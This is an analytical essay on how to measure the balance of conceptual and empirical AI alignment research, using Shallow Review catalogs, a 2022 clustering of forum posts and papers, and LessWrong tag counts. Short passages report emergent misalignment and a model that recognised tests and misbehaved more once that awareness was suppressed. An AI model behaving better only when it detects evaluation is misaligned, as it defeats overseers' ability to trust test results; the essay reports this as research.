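| Maths/philosophy, alone or with another label | 9 | 3 |
| Other combinations | 8 | 10 |
| "Mixed" | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 56 | 40 |

The 2025 count includes only four of the nine theory agendas, so three is a minimum for the number labelled maths/philosophy. The two columns are therefore not reliable evidence of a trend.

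Even within 2024, the conceptual share depends on how one counts. Six agendas (11%) have maths/philosophy as their only label, and nine (16%) have it alone or in combination. But 14 agendas (25%) are in the section the same reviewers called theory. Five of those 14, including Kosoy's agenda and natural abstractions, are labelled only "cognitive", so counting by the maths/philosophy label misses them.

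The section heading is imperfect too. The section includes shard theory, which began as a theory of how values form in trained agents but which the reviewers describe as "now more of an empirical ML agenda". It also includes work on aligning AI with many people's values at once, which they labelled "engineering?". Three agendas outside the section were mainly conceptual in 2024: formal guarantees of safety, designs for AI systems that settle for "good enough", and Byrnes's theory of social instincts. Adding these three and removing the first two brings the conceptual count to 15 of 56 agendas, or 27%, more than twice the figure from the maths/philosophy label alone.

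The reviewers call the labels their best guess, and two neighbouring entries from 2025 have different labels despite describing similar work. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) gives the label "engineering" to an agenda that steers a model by manipulating its internal representations or the probabilities of its next words. The other agenda steers a model by modifying its internal activity and has the label "engineering / cognitive". A researcher could reasonably put the same experiment under either agenda.

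The other half of Ngo's grid may better explain why people choose theory. In the 2024 edition, six of the 14 agendas in the theory section aim at the worst case, in which an AI system may seek power and deceive its developers without having practised. Only seven of the other 42 labelled agendas do, counting one marked as partly worst-case. Experiments are less reassuring if a system could pass every test while planning to misbehave, so a proof about all such systems looks more attractive. The mix of methods could therefore change because researchers revise how dangerous they expect future systems to be, as well as because they change their minds about which methods work.

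### Counting people

Theory's share is even smaller by estimated staff than by outputs, but the staff estimates are much rougher. The largest entry in every edition is the AI companies' own training work, which the reviewers called "prosaic alignment" in 2023 and "iterative alignment" from 2024. They estimated its staff at about 1,000 FTEs in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025.

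In 2025 the reviewers listed safeguards around models (over 100 FTEs) and AI-generated training data (50 to 150 FTEs) as separate agendas, and both involve the same companies. The reviewers may also have changed whom they count. The lower estimate therefore doesn't show that half of these people left. Either way, the change in this one entry was several times the size of the whole theory section.

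The next table compares theory with the other topics, with and without iterative alignment. Most estimates after 2023 are ranges such as "1–10", so the table gives the lowest and highest totals. It counts "100+" as 100 and omits entries without a number. It also omits the separate entries for organisations, whose staff often appear under a topic as well. The 2025 row does not cover evaluations, agent foundations or a few smaller agendas.

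| Edition | Theory section (FTEs) | Other topics (FTEs) | Theory share without iterative alignment | Theory share with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 69 | about 287 | 19% | 5% |
| 2024 | 35–196 | 334–736 | 4–37% | 2–13% |
| 2025 | 14–73 | 762–2,099 | 1–9% | 1–5% |

For 2023, including iterative alignment lowers the theory share from 19% to 5%. One reason to leave it out is that the reviewers doubted it was an agenda. A reason to keep it is that this is how companies try to align the models people use. The 19% is a share of the people who chose a research direction because of concerns about advanced AI, while the 5% is a share of everybody whose job affects how a model behaves, including many who would not say they work on alignment.

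The 2024 ranges are wide enough to fit nearly any trend. Nine of the 14 theory entries give the range "1–10", which could mean a team of two or a team of nine.

The 2025 figures show fairly firmly that interpretability had at least four times as many FTEs as theory, even on the estimates most favourable to theory. The interpretability agendas add up to between 384 and 934 FTEs. Two of them, "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability, list the same ten people and the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs, so one is probably a duplicate. Without it, the minimum is 354. The theory agendas in the table have at most 73, and agent foundations might add another ten or so.

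The apparent fall since 2023, from 19% to 9% at most, is less certain. Of the 69 FTEs in the 2023 theory section, 39 were in agendas that later editions moved to other sections. These agendas were two plans for formal guarantees, the company Conjecture's attempt to build AI that reasons in steps people can follow, and the work of two groups on cooperation between AI systems. Without them, the theory section has 30 FTEs, or 8% of the total excluding iterative alignment, which is within the range for 2025.

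Interpretability grew on these estimates, from about 140 FTEs in the 2023 entries that correspond to the 2025 section to at least 354 in 2025. A few of the 2023 entries had no number, so the real increase was smaller, but it was probably still large. Theory went from 30 FTEs to somewhere between 14 and 73, so the number of theorists may have fallen by half or doubled.

### Can the editions be compared?

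The share of agendas in the theory section fell from 37% in 2023 (18 of 49) to 30% in 2024 (14 of 46) and 12% in 2025 (9 of 74). These are simple counts that leave out the entries for whole organisations.

Much of the fall in theory's share comes from how the reviewers drew their categories. In 2023 and 2024, the main division was between understanding models and controlling them, with theory as a separate section. In 2025, the main division was between black-box and white-box work. Multi-agent work got its own section, and so did evaluations, which the reviewers called "so massive". The two evaluations entries in 2024, one for testing abilities and one for red-teaming, became 12 in 2025. The added entries alone lower theory's share, even if no theorist stopped working.

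The reviewers also decided to name agendas less after particular people and more after the type of solution. Altair's small group had its own entry in 2024, but in 2025 all five of its named members appear under the broader heading of agent foundations, alongside researchers from other groups. Theory had many entries with only a few people each, so merging them reduced its count more than it would have reduced that of a large field such as interpretability.

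A fairer comparison would use the boundaries of 2023 throughout. That means counting cooperation, other multi-agent work and formal guarantees as theory, and treating the 12 kinds of evaluation as two:

| Edition | Theory by the 2023 boundaries | All other agendas | Theory share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18 | 31 | 37% |
| 2024 | 16 | 30 | 35% |
| 2025 | 17 | 47 | 27% |

The fall is now ten percentage points instead of 25. The number of theory agendas hardly changed, and their share fell almost entirely because the number of other agendas grew by half. The full counts from Larks's reviews showed a similar pattern between 2016 and 2021.

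This correction is crude. It counts the 2025 multi-agent section as theory even though that section includes practical tools, which makes the theory share look more stable than it was. But some of the new black-box agendas may also be old ones that the reviewers split. The 2025 edition has five agendas on training data, covering filtering, poisoning, quality, AI-generated examples and how stories about AI affect models trained on them. Treating these as one agenda would raise the theory share to 28%.

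At least part of the growth in empirical agendas is real, because at least one new agenda came from a surprising discovery. In early 2025, researchers found that training a language model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. They called this emergent misalignment. Dozens of people then tried to replicate, explain or prevent it, and the reviewers listed 17 outputs on it in its first year, nearly twice as many as for agent foundations.

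The wider search may also have changed the mix, although it is hard to say in which direction. Academic papers found by keyword are more likely than Alignment Forum posts to report experiments. But the reviewers also expanded their search from the Forum's top 100 posts to all of them, which should have brought in more unpopular theory. They admit that they mostly capture work on problems one can already write a paper about, which often excludes early conceptual work.

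The editions are hard to compare, mainly because none applied the later categories to the earlier links. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety describes the 2025 taxonomy as "specific to this year" and likely to be adapted again. The team published its data and code, so another researcher could classify the outputs of all three editions by one rule. Until someone does, the series is much better evidence of each year's mix than of how the mix changed.

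### Activity and progress

One commenter told the reviewers not to publish the 2024 edition because its length would fool people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress. The reviewers replied that the review was still worth doing, but they conceded most of the objection by warning that "activity is not the same as progress" and that each reader would have to judge whether the work helps. The next edition was more than twice as long, mainly because the team had searched harder.

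Sparse coding had 44 outputs in 2025, more than any other interpretability agenda. That year, a team at Google DeepMind reported that the method had done poorly on practical tasks and gave it lower priority. Other critics found that two networks trained on the same data learned different features. The 44 outputs include attempts to fix these problems and papers that document them. The high count is evidence that many people were working on the method, which could still be a dead end.

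Leech wrote about progress separately, in the editorial *AI in 2025* (2025). Its main conclusion about safety is that the world was still relying on iterative alignment and a stack of other techniques that everybody admits are weak individually. Models were not becoming much harder to trick into giving harmful answers. The practical improvements came mostly from safeguards, extra models that check the main model's inputs or outputs.

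Leech's "great safety discovery of the year" was that bad behaviours in current models are correlated, as in emergent misalignment, and Leech thought this was good news on balance. One reason for hope is that a model may have something like a single representation of good behaviour, which researchers who study the correlation aim to find and strengthen. The finding came from experiments, but its importance depends on what the models have learned, which is a conceptual question.

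The editorial is more pessimistic about evaluations, which account for almost a quarter of the outputs listed for 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests as tests 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness by altering the model's internal activity, the rate of misbehaviour in artificial tests rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%, so some of the good results had apparently depended on the model knowing it was being tested.

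Leech also takes seriously an opposing argument by nostalgebraist. Many test scenarios read like bad fiction about evil machines, so a model that misbehaves in one may be playing a part in the story. On this view, the tests exaggerate how dangerous the models are. To find out which problem is larger, researchers would need more realistic scenarios and a clearer idea of what separates scheming from acting out a story about scheming. More runs of the same tests would not settle it. Part of this work is conceptual, though a catalog would probably list it under evaluations.

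Leech wanted to end with a single number for how much safer or more dangerous the year had made things, but could not produce one. Doing so would require knowing how well the techniques work in combination, and companies do not say which ones they combine. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their failures are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks. Outside researchers mostly test one method at a time, which adds papers without showing which case is closer to the truth.

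## What did a machine analysis of forum posts and papers find?

A computer can sort thousands of documents by a single rule, whereas nobody applied a single rule across the three Shallow Reviews. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) sorted 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers this way. Nearly two-thirds of the articles fell into groups they called theoretical. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. However, the computer grouped articles by the content of their opening text, so the result is only indirect evidence about research methods.

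The project came out of AI Safety Camp, a programme in which people new to the field do research together. The team thought that newcomers struggled to navigate the literature, and that existing lists were incomplete, out of date and hard for software to read. They gathered about 54 million words from papers, forums, blogs, books, wikis, a newsletter and interviews, but analyzed only the Alignment Forum and arXiv, the two largest non-overlapping sources. They also collected about 28,000 LessWrong posts, but only as a baseline for comparison, so the analysis doesn't count alignment research that appeared on LessWrong and never reached the Forum.

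### From text to five groups

The team first turned each article into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. They used SPECTER, a language model trained on scientific papers and the citations between them so that related papers get similar numbers. SPECTER takes a title and an abstract as input. Many forum posts have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs. Authors' names and text after the abstract or opening paragraphs, including most descriptions of method, did not affect the embedding.

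The 768 numbers work like coordinates. Two articles about decision theory should be close together, and an article about training robots should be some distance away. The next step, k-means clustering, divides the articles into a fixed number of groups so that each one is as close as possible to the centre of its group. In symbols, it tries to minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the position of article *i* and *μ<sub>c(i)</sub>* is the centre of the group it belongs to. The program starts with provisional centres and assigns each article to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its articles and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Every article ends up in exactly one group, even if it is almost halfway between two.

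The team had to choose the number of groups, and settled on five. Adding groups always brings articles closer to the centre of their group, so the team looked for the point where another group would help much less. They acknowledge that the choice of five is partly subjective.

Because 768 dimensions can't be pictured, the team also drew a flat map of the articles, solely for illustration. They used UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring articles near each other, and set it to consider 250 neighbours for each article. Other settings gave much the same picture, though it became unstable below 40. A reader of *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (2022), the team's post announcing the work, worried that they had grouped the articles using this flat map and lost information. The team replied that k-means had used all 768 numbers.

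The team then named each group by skimming its articles and looking at who had written the most, and checked the names against the group's most common words. The paper's appendix uses different names for some groups, such as "language modeling" for "tool alignment".

### The five groups and how they changed

| Group | Articles | Share | Most prolific authors (articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 31% | Stuart Armstrong (154), Scott Garrabrant (95), Abram Demski (94) |
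| Value alignment | 670 | 21% | Stuart Armstrong (54), Steve Byrnes (32), Paul Christiano (29) |
| Tool alignment | 593 | 19% | Jacob Steinhardt (20), Dan Hendrycks (17), Evan Hubinger (14) |
| Agent alignment | 567 | 18% | Sergey Levine (55), Pieter Abbeel (34), Anca Dragan (29) |
| AI governance | 383 | 12% | Daniel Kokotajlo (21), Allan Dafoe (19), Gordon Worley (11) |

Alignment foundations covers attempts to build a formal and conceptual basis for the field. Common words in this group include "utility function", "counterfactual" and "proof". Value alignment covers working out what people want and stopping AI systems from acting against it. Agent alignment concerns systems that act in an environment, usually after training by trial and error with rewards. Tool alignment concerns systems that turn an input into an output, with large language models as the team's main example. Language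 models now also act as agents, so the distinction between tool and agent alignment is less clear than it was.

Kirchner and colleagues describe foundations, value alignment and governance as theoretical, and the other two groups as applied. By their figures, 64% of the articles are theoretical. Excluding governance, which most technical catalogs leave out or list separately, the share is 59%.

The group sizes add up to 3,201, although only 2,845 posts and papers were supposed to be included. The paper does not explain the extra 356. They can't come from overlap between groups, because k-means puts each article in only one. The dates don't explain them either. The team analysed a copy of the forum from 21 March 2022, while *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), the documentation for the published data, dates the source counts to 4 June. The forum should have had fewer posts in March, which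 would make the gap larger.

Duplicates are one plausible cause. The team said they removed duplicates from their list of arXiv papers when extracting the text, but a few hundred may have remained in the version they analysed. Another possible cause is that the analysis included most of the 372 reports they had collected from outside arXiv, although the paper says it covered only the two main sources.

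The 356 extra articles make the shares less precise, but theoretical work is still the majority. The foundations group's true share would be 22% if all the extra articles were in it and 35% if none were. By the same reasoning, the three theoretical groups together make up between 59% and 72% of the 2,845 documents.

Kirchner and colleagues plotted each group's share by year but did not report the numbers, so the change over time is harder to measure. They write that the field began with foundations research and that several other areas emerged in parallel as it grew. This fits the usual account, in which the field started as theory and added experiments later.

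The shares for early years are based on very few articles, though. The team reports growth from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. In a year with 20 articles, five essays by one person make up a quarter of the total. The forum's pre-2018 posts also came from MIRI's older site, which discouraged most work on machine learning, so the early posts favored theory.

### Theory on the forum, applied work on arXiv

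The team found that the three theoretical groups appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum and the two applied groups mostly on arXiv. Theoretical work was in the majority partly because forum posts made up 75% of the documents. Counting only arXiv papers would have given much more weight to applied work, so a catalog that searches only one of the two sources could misrepresent the balance.

The division is not complete. The two applied groups contain 1,160 articles, more than the 707 arXiv papers. Even if all of those papers and all 356 unexplained extras were applied, about 100 applied articles must have come from the forum. If all the papers but none of the extras were applied, about 450 must have come from there.

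A forum post and a paper can also represent very different amounts of work. Forum posts usually had one author or a small team, partly because the site did not let all users add co-authors until 2019. Some arXiv papers had more than 60 authors, including a 2021 paper on language models that write computer code. Each counts as one article, the same as a post one person wrote in an afternoon. As the team points out, long author lists can exaggerate how many people did much of the work. Counting people instead of articles would probably still give a larger applied share.

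The finding may also be partly circular. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* warns that format differences between posts and papers could bias the embedding. An abstract summarises a whole paper, while the first paragraphs of a post may only explain why the author became interested in the question. If SPECTER partly separates the two formats, k-means will tend to produce groups dominated by one site. People who then label those groups as theoretical or applied will find theory and applied work on different sites.

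Format can't explain all of the grouping, because the forum-heavy articles fell into three groups with different vocabularies. The most prolific authors also differed from group to group, even though the analysis did not use their names. A useful check would be to embed the same research twice, once from its arXiv abstract and once from a forum post about it, and see whether both versions land in the same group. Kirchner and colleagues do not report such a test.

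### Similar wording and different methods

Articles in the same group are similar in meaning, but the paper's discussion section says this "does not imply similarity in methodology or underlying research agenda". That is the most important caveat for a count of conceptual and empirical work. An essay arguing that AI systems will exploit flaws in their rewards has much the same vocabulary as an experiment in which they do, so the two could fall in the same group.

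The theorem by Richens and colleagues about agents and their world models is an example of work that could be misclassified. Its abstract has to mention agents, goals and environments, as an abstract about training game-playing systems would. If it had existed in 2022, k-means might well have put it in the agent alignment group, and a reader using the team's division would have counted a proof as applied work.

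Errors are possible in both directions. Value alignment counts as theoretical, but researchers also study human preferences by training models on people's choices. The analysis may have put forum essays about language models under tool alignment. The 64% figure is therefore a rough measure of the share of writing on traditionally theoretical topics.

Later readers have treated the groups as more clearly defined than the analysis showed. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), a survey, uses the five groups to organise the field and adds the word "empirical" to the name of the agent alignment group. Its examples of that group include assistance games, although much of the early work on these is mathematical. It also lists adversarial training under both agent and tool alignment. This is sensible for a method with several uses, but k-means assigns each item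 to only one group.

The team also warned that some important topics may have no public documents because researchers consider them dangerous to discuss, and that counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about. A difficult problem that produces one paper in three years, for example, looks thirty times smaller than a topic that produces ten a year. The main analysis left out blogs and reports, but the team thought this caused little bias because many of them also appear or are mentioned on the Alignment Forum.

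### How a few authors can make a trend

The five most prolific authors in alignment foundations were Armstrong, Garrabrant, Demski, John Wentworth and a person who writes as Diffractor. The paper credits them with 154, 95, 94, 57 and 44 articles, a total of 444, or 45% of the 988 articles in the group.

The true share is somewhat lower because the 444 counts an article twice if two of these authors wrote it. Most forum posts had a single author, so the overlap is probably small. Even if Demski had written all 94 of his articles with one of the other four, the five would still have written 350 different articles, or 35% of the group.

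The other groups depended less on their leading authors. The same sum is 29% for agent alignment, 25% for value alignment, 18% for governance and 13% for tool alignment. Leading authors in agent alignment publish mainly on arXiv, where teams are larger, so co-authorship probably inflates that group's figure more than the one for foundations. The real difference in concentration between the two groups may therefore be greater.

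Kirchner and colleagues measured inequality between authors with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the number of articles by researcher *i*, *n* is the number of researchers and *x̄* is their average:

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The formula compares every researcher's article count with every other researcher's. If five researchers write four articles each, all the differences are zero, so *G* is 0. If one of them writes 16 and the others write one each, *G* is 0.6. It approaches 1 when a single member of a large group writes everything. Foundations had the highest coefficient of the five groups, though the paper shows the values only in a chart.

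The leading authors' share of the total is more useful than the Gini coefficient for judging a trend. A field with two researchers who each write 100 posts has a coefficient of zero, yet its output halves if one of them leaves. If the five leading authors in foundations had all moved to other work, the group's output could have fallen by more than a third while everyone else carried on as before. A chart would then have shown a decline in theory that was due to five people changing jobs.

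Armstrong is among the top five authors in four of the five groups, with 239 articles in all, or about 7% of everything the team sorted. The announcement post mentions him as the exception to its finding that different people led different groups.

### The decline that came from an old list

The team's first chart of publications by year seemed to show a sharp fall in arXiv papers after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. Since applied work was mostly on arXiv, this would have meant the field was moving back towards theory.

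Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the apparent decline in papers came from gaps in their own collection. They had started with the bibliography by Riedel and Deibel and added papers from two other lists, the Alignment Newsletter and their own reading. When a reader asked how they knew the decline was false, they answered that many of these lists dated from 2020 or earlier and nobody had updated them, so newer papers were missing.

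To find the missing papers, the team trained a classifier to score each paper by how much it resembles known alignment research. The positive examples were their 707 papers, and the negative examples were 1,679 other arXiv papers that those cited. They trained the classifier on the embeddings of 80% of both sets and tested it on the remaining 20%.

The classifier had an AUC of 0.75 in this test, so if one paper is picked at random from each set, it gives the alignment paper the higher score 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect classifier 100%. The classifier was also good at rejecting quantum physics papers, which is a much easier task. It accepted most Alignment Forum posts, although it was trained only on papers.

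The team then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those that scored above 75%. They chose this cut-off after looking at the scores of forum posts and skimming the results. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as they had collected by hand. In the corrected chart, the number of arXiv papers grew as fast as the number of forum posts.

The correction was right about the cause, but an AUC of 0.75 still allows many mistakes. Suppose a section has 50,000 papers, 1,000 of them about alignment. A classifier that accepts half of the alignment papers and 5% of the rest could have this AUC. It would accept 500 relevant papers and 2,450 irrelevant ones. As the section grew, the classifier would accept more irrelevant papers, even if the number of alignment papers stayed the same.

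The team's actual error rate may have been lower than in this example. Telling alignment papers from the papers they cite is harder than telling them from AI research in general. Some of the cited papers were probably about alignment too, because the team had been very cautious about what they added by hand. If so, the test counted some correct answers as errors. Still, the corrected chart is stronger evidence that the decline was false than it is of how fast alignment research grew.

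The team sorted the articles into groups before adding the missing papers. The group sizes, and apparently the chart of shares by year, therefore understate recent work on arXiv, which was mostly applied. With the additions, forum posts fall from 75% to about 29% of the documents, assuming the new papers don't duplicate the old ones. If all the additions were applied work, the theoretical share would fall from 64% to 26%. The true share is probably higher, because some additions were surely theoretical and others had nothing to do with alignment. But the range is so wide that we can infer little about the field as a whole from the original majority for theory.

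Another reader asked whether the five groups would remain after the new papers were added. The team had redrawn the flat map with those papers and found the original groups still in separate regions, which is mildly reassuring. They had not rerun k-means, and they replied that the groups might look slightly different if they did. The new papers would have made up more than 60% of the enlarged set. They also filled some of the space between foundations and agent alignment, so foundations research had looked isolated partly because these papers were missing.

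### Later analyses

Volunteers at the AI Safety Info project later took over the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* and made it more selective. The 2022 version had more than 41,000 texts, about 28,000 of them LessWrong posts. The later version has 14,271 texts and includes only selected LessWrong posts. It also draws on OpenAI's research pages, the Transformer Circuits Thread on interpretability and the ML Safety Newsletter, none of which were on the 2022 source list. Comparing the two versions would therefore exaggerate any growth in experimental work. The volunteers also warn that the LessWrong posts overrepresent doom and existential risk.

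Nobody seems to have repeated the grouping on the later version. In the discussion of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a developer of the dataset's software said the public copy was out of date and that they themselves were the main reason for the delay. Another reader suggested clustering the roughly 4,000 papers in Corm's new database and asking a language model to describe each group. Corm was instead working on a way to add forum posts and blogs, starting from the older project's software.

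*From Paperclips to Bombs*, a later study of LessWrong, comes closer to measuring a change over time. It covers 884 posts about AI risk and alignment from November 2021 to November 2023, one year either side of ChatGPT's release. The researchers wrote 32 sample sentences about abstract risks, such as tiny machines turning the Earth into paperclips, and 32 about tangible ones, such as people tricking ChatGPT into giving harmful answers. A program compared each post with both sets. Posts shifted towards tangible risks after ChatGPT came out, and again by a smaller amount after GPT-4.

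Most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, so the change did not come from one group replacing another. The researchers first collected 901 posts by 454 authors, an average of about two each, which makes it less likely that a handful of people produced the trend.

The method may have exaggerated the shift. At least one of the sample sentences about tangible risks names ChatGPT, so posts written after its release were more likely to match it. The categories also describe what people worried about, not how they studied it. An essay on how criminals might misuse a chatbot is conceptual work about a tangible risk, while an experiment on whether models seek power is empirical but could resemble the abstract sentences.

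A more recent study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), used machine grouping more cautiously. It compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used embeddings and automatic clusters to explore the papers, then developed categories of risks and remedies over three rounds. One of the two researchers assigned each paper to up to three categories by hand, working in random order and seeing only the title and abstract.

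Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the 2022 analysis as evidence that much new safety research appears outside peer-reviewed venues. They therefore added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, but did not add forum posts as a category. That omission alone probably leaves their safety collection with less theory than the 2022 dataset, so comparing the two cannot show a trend.

They also had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the full papers and score each one on two four-point scales with written definitions: how far it engaged with the other field, and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. With similar instructions, a language model could judge whether a paper's main evidence comes from experiments on trained models. SPECTER could not do this because it only converts each abstract into 768 numbers.

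## What can post counts, tags and karma show about the change?

No published series seems to divide posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum into conceptual and empirical work year by year. Existing figures cover how much people write about AI, which risks they discuss and how many posts have each tag. An analyst could build such a series from the forums' data, but the results would depend heavily on when users introduced each tag and which posts the analyst left out.

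### Published trends

The best-documented change is the growth in the number of AI posts. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a post by the LessWrong team, compares the site's six broadest tags, which include AI, rationality and world modeling. In 2021 none of them covered more than 30% of posts. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose steeply, while the other topics stayed about level. The comparison leaves out posts with negative scores, and AI's share was even larger when the minimum score was set higher.

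The team thought several events had coincided. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, published two bleak posts about humanity's chances. The language model PaLM and the image generator DALL-E 2 came out, and new training programmes had begun to bring people into full-time safety work. The extra posts therefore included both new research and many informal reactions to the news. A count of AI posts doesn't distinguish between the two or show what methods the research used.

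Most published figures for the Alignment Forum are totals. It had about 2,000 posts by its third birthday in 2021, and the copy that Kirchner and colleagues analysed in 2022 contained 2,138. The small difference doesn't show that posting nearly stopped, because the first figure is rounded and the two counts may have followed different rules. The Forum is also selective, so a yearly count would partly measure how much its selectors accepted.

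*From Paperclips to Bombs* comes closer to tracking method over time. By its simplest measure, the share of posts mainly about tangible risks rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after. The researchers also noticed that people nearly always wrote about abstract risks in a philosophical style and about tangible ones in a more scientific style. If that held for all 884 posts, the shift toward tangible risks would also roughly measure a shift in method. But the researchers based this observation on a close reading of 20 posts and comments, followed by six more posts.

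The program matched the researchers' agreed classification on 85% of the 40 posts they checked. That is respectable, since any two human readers agreed only about 80% of the time before discussing the posts. Random mistakes at this rate would tend to hide a real change, whereas the bias from sample sentences that mention ChatGPT could make a change appear where there was none.

### What the tag totals show

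LessWrong publishes the number of posts under each tag. On 22 August 2026 the totals for six relevant topics were:

| Topic | Usual kind of work | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Conceptual | 345 |
| Decision theory | Conceptual | 590 |
| Corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it) | Conceptual | 216 |
| Interpretability | Empirical | 1,493 |
| AI evaluations | Empirical | 444 |
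| Language models | Empirical | 1,240 |

The conceptual tags add up to 1,151 posts and the empirical tags to 3,177. Both totals are too high because some posts have several of these tags. Even without any overlap, the six tags would cover only about a fifth of the 20,017 posts tagged AI. Many of the others cover subjects such as governance or forecasting.

These totals do not show a trend, because they have no dates. Decision theory would have 590 posts whether people wrote them all before 2015 or all last year. The totals could be the same whether attention had shifted from decision theory to interpretability or both topics had grown at the same rate. Comparing a tag's total on two dates is not enough either, because the difference includes older posts that people tagged between those dates.

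The totals also show that people use the tags unevenly. Only eight posts have the tag "AI Alignment". Two "information theory" tags, which differ by a capital letter, have 91 and 159 posts. "Emergent misalignment" has 14 posts, but the 2025 Shallow Review listed 17 outputs from the subject's first year alone. Some of those outputs were papers that may never have had a LessWrong post, but dozens of people worked on the subject, so users have probably left many relevant posts untagged.

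### How to build a yearly series

An analyst would first download every AI post with its date, tags, score, author and any outside link. *From Paperclips to Bombs* got a list of posts and their details from LessWrong's API, an interface that lets programs request data, and then collected the text from the web pages.

The analyst should then fix the list of conceptual and empirical tags before looking at any results, since with hundreds of tags it is easy to find a few that show the expected trend. The share in year *y* is

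$$s_y=\frac{|C_y|}{|A_y|}$$

where *A<sub>y</sub>* is the set of all AI posts from that year and *C<sub>y</sub>* is the set of those with at least one of the conceptual tags. Because *C<sub>y</sub>* is a set of posts, a post with both "agent foundations" and "decision theory" counts once. Dividing by all AI posts matters because of the surge in 2022, when nearly every AI topic could have grown in absolute terms.

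*EA EDA* used a similar method for the EA Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money. It plots each topic's share of posts during 2023 as a 21-day rolling average. AI safety became the leading topic in March, probably because of GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The method would be harder to apply over ten years, because many of the posts are older than the tags.

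The agent foundations tag probably dates from 2022. In a note about a Christmas editing session, a LessWrong user lists it among the tags they had just added, and the edit history of LessWrong's main AI page has a large revision on 25 December 2022. Only eight of the 280 posts on LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page on 22 September 2026 were from before 2022. Kirchner and colleagues had put 988 articles in their foundations group by spring 2022, and although their group was broader, that can't account for a difference of more than a hundredfold.

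The gap is most obvious for the posts that the LessWrong team imported from MIRI's old forum. That forum existed for agent foundations, yet the earliest post under the tag is from April 2018. A chart of this tag would start almost empty and then climb, even if people had written the same amount of theory every year. If the imported posts have the general AI tag, they would further distort the tag's share of AI posts by adding to the denominator but not the numerator. An analyst could start the series in 2023, or have people or a language model retag every post by one rule.

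A post can also belong to both classes. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* compares the training of neural networks with an idealized theory of prediction, and it has both the agent foundations and interpretability tags. The simplest solution is to count such posts as a third class, which also measures the overlap.

A more basic difficulty is that the tags name topics, so one tag can cover both empirical and conceptual work. LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* page lists experiments such as *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* alongside *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* and essays on whether interpretability is useful. The agent foundations page includes *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* and an article about customer service chatbots.

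Misclassifying a fraction of the posts in a large tag can produce an error larger than a small tag's total. If 30% of the 1,493 interpretability posts were conceptual, those roughly 450 posts would outnumber all the agent foundations posts. To track methods rather than topics over time, an analyst would need to read a random sample of posts from each tag in each year and estimate what fraction was conceptual.

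Link posts need a separate counting rule. Twelve of the 280 agent foundations posts link to papers on arXiv or in conference proceedings, so adding posts to a count of papers would count that work twice. Counting only posts would hide the size of some projects. For example, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a major experiment in sparse coding, appears as a two-minute post with a link. The person who posts a link may not have worked on the paper, so the number of experiments on LessWrong partly depends on how often readers share them.

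### An example with agent foundations

The LessWrong list of 22 September 2026 gives each post's date and score, which is enough for the top half of the fraction:

| Year of post | All posts | Exactly 1 point | 10 points or more | 100 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 2022 | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 2023 | 39 | 0 | 35 | 6 |
| 2024 | 29 | 0 | 27 | 3 |
| 2025 | 88 | 15 | 61 | 4 |
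| 2026, to 22 September | 103 | 45 | 52 | 5 |
| Total | 280 | 60 | 194 | 24 |

Agent foundations posts more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, from 39 to 88. This doesn't show that theory's share of AI posts grew, because the total number of AI posts in each year is missing. Suppose there were 3,000 in 2023, which would give agent foundations a share of 1.3%. Its share would then have fallen by 2025 if the site had more than about 6,800 AI posts that year.

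The cut-off changes this threshold. Among posts with at least ten points, the number on agent foundations grew from 35 to 61, so the topic's share would fall if AI posts with at least ten points grew by more than about 75%. Both counts need the same cut-off, because dividing the 61 posts by all AI posts would understate the topic's share.

The tag index listed 345 posts for agent foundations in August, but the September list had only 280, about a fifth fewer, and the difference is unexplained. If the missing posts are mostly old, the growth since 2023 is exaggerated. Two titles also appear twice, each posted again on the same day, so counting posts by web address would include both copies.

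### Posts written with language models

In 2026 nearly half of the agent foundations posts had one point, which probably means that nobody except the author had voted. The 2026 list stops on 22 September. At the same posting rate, the full year would have about 142 posts, 61% more than in 2025. Without the one-point posts, the rise is only 9%, from 73 to about 80.

Language models may be responsible for many of the posts. When LessWrong adopted its first policy on machine-written text in March 2025, it was receiving a growing number of posts that looked at least partly machine-written. The policy barred first-time writers from using any AI text, and required established users to spend at least one minute on every 50 words and vouch for the result.

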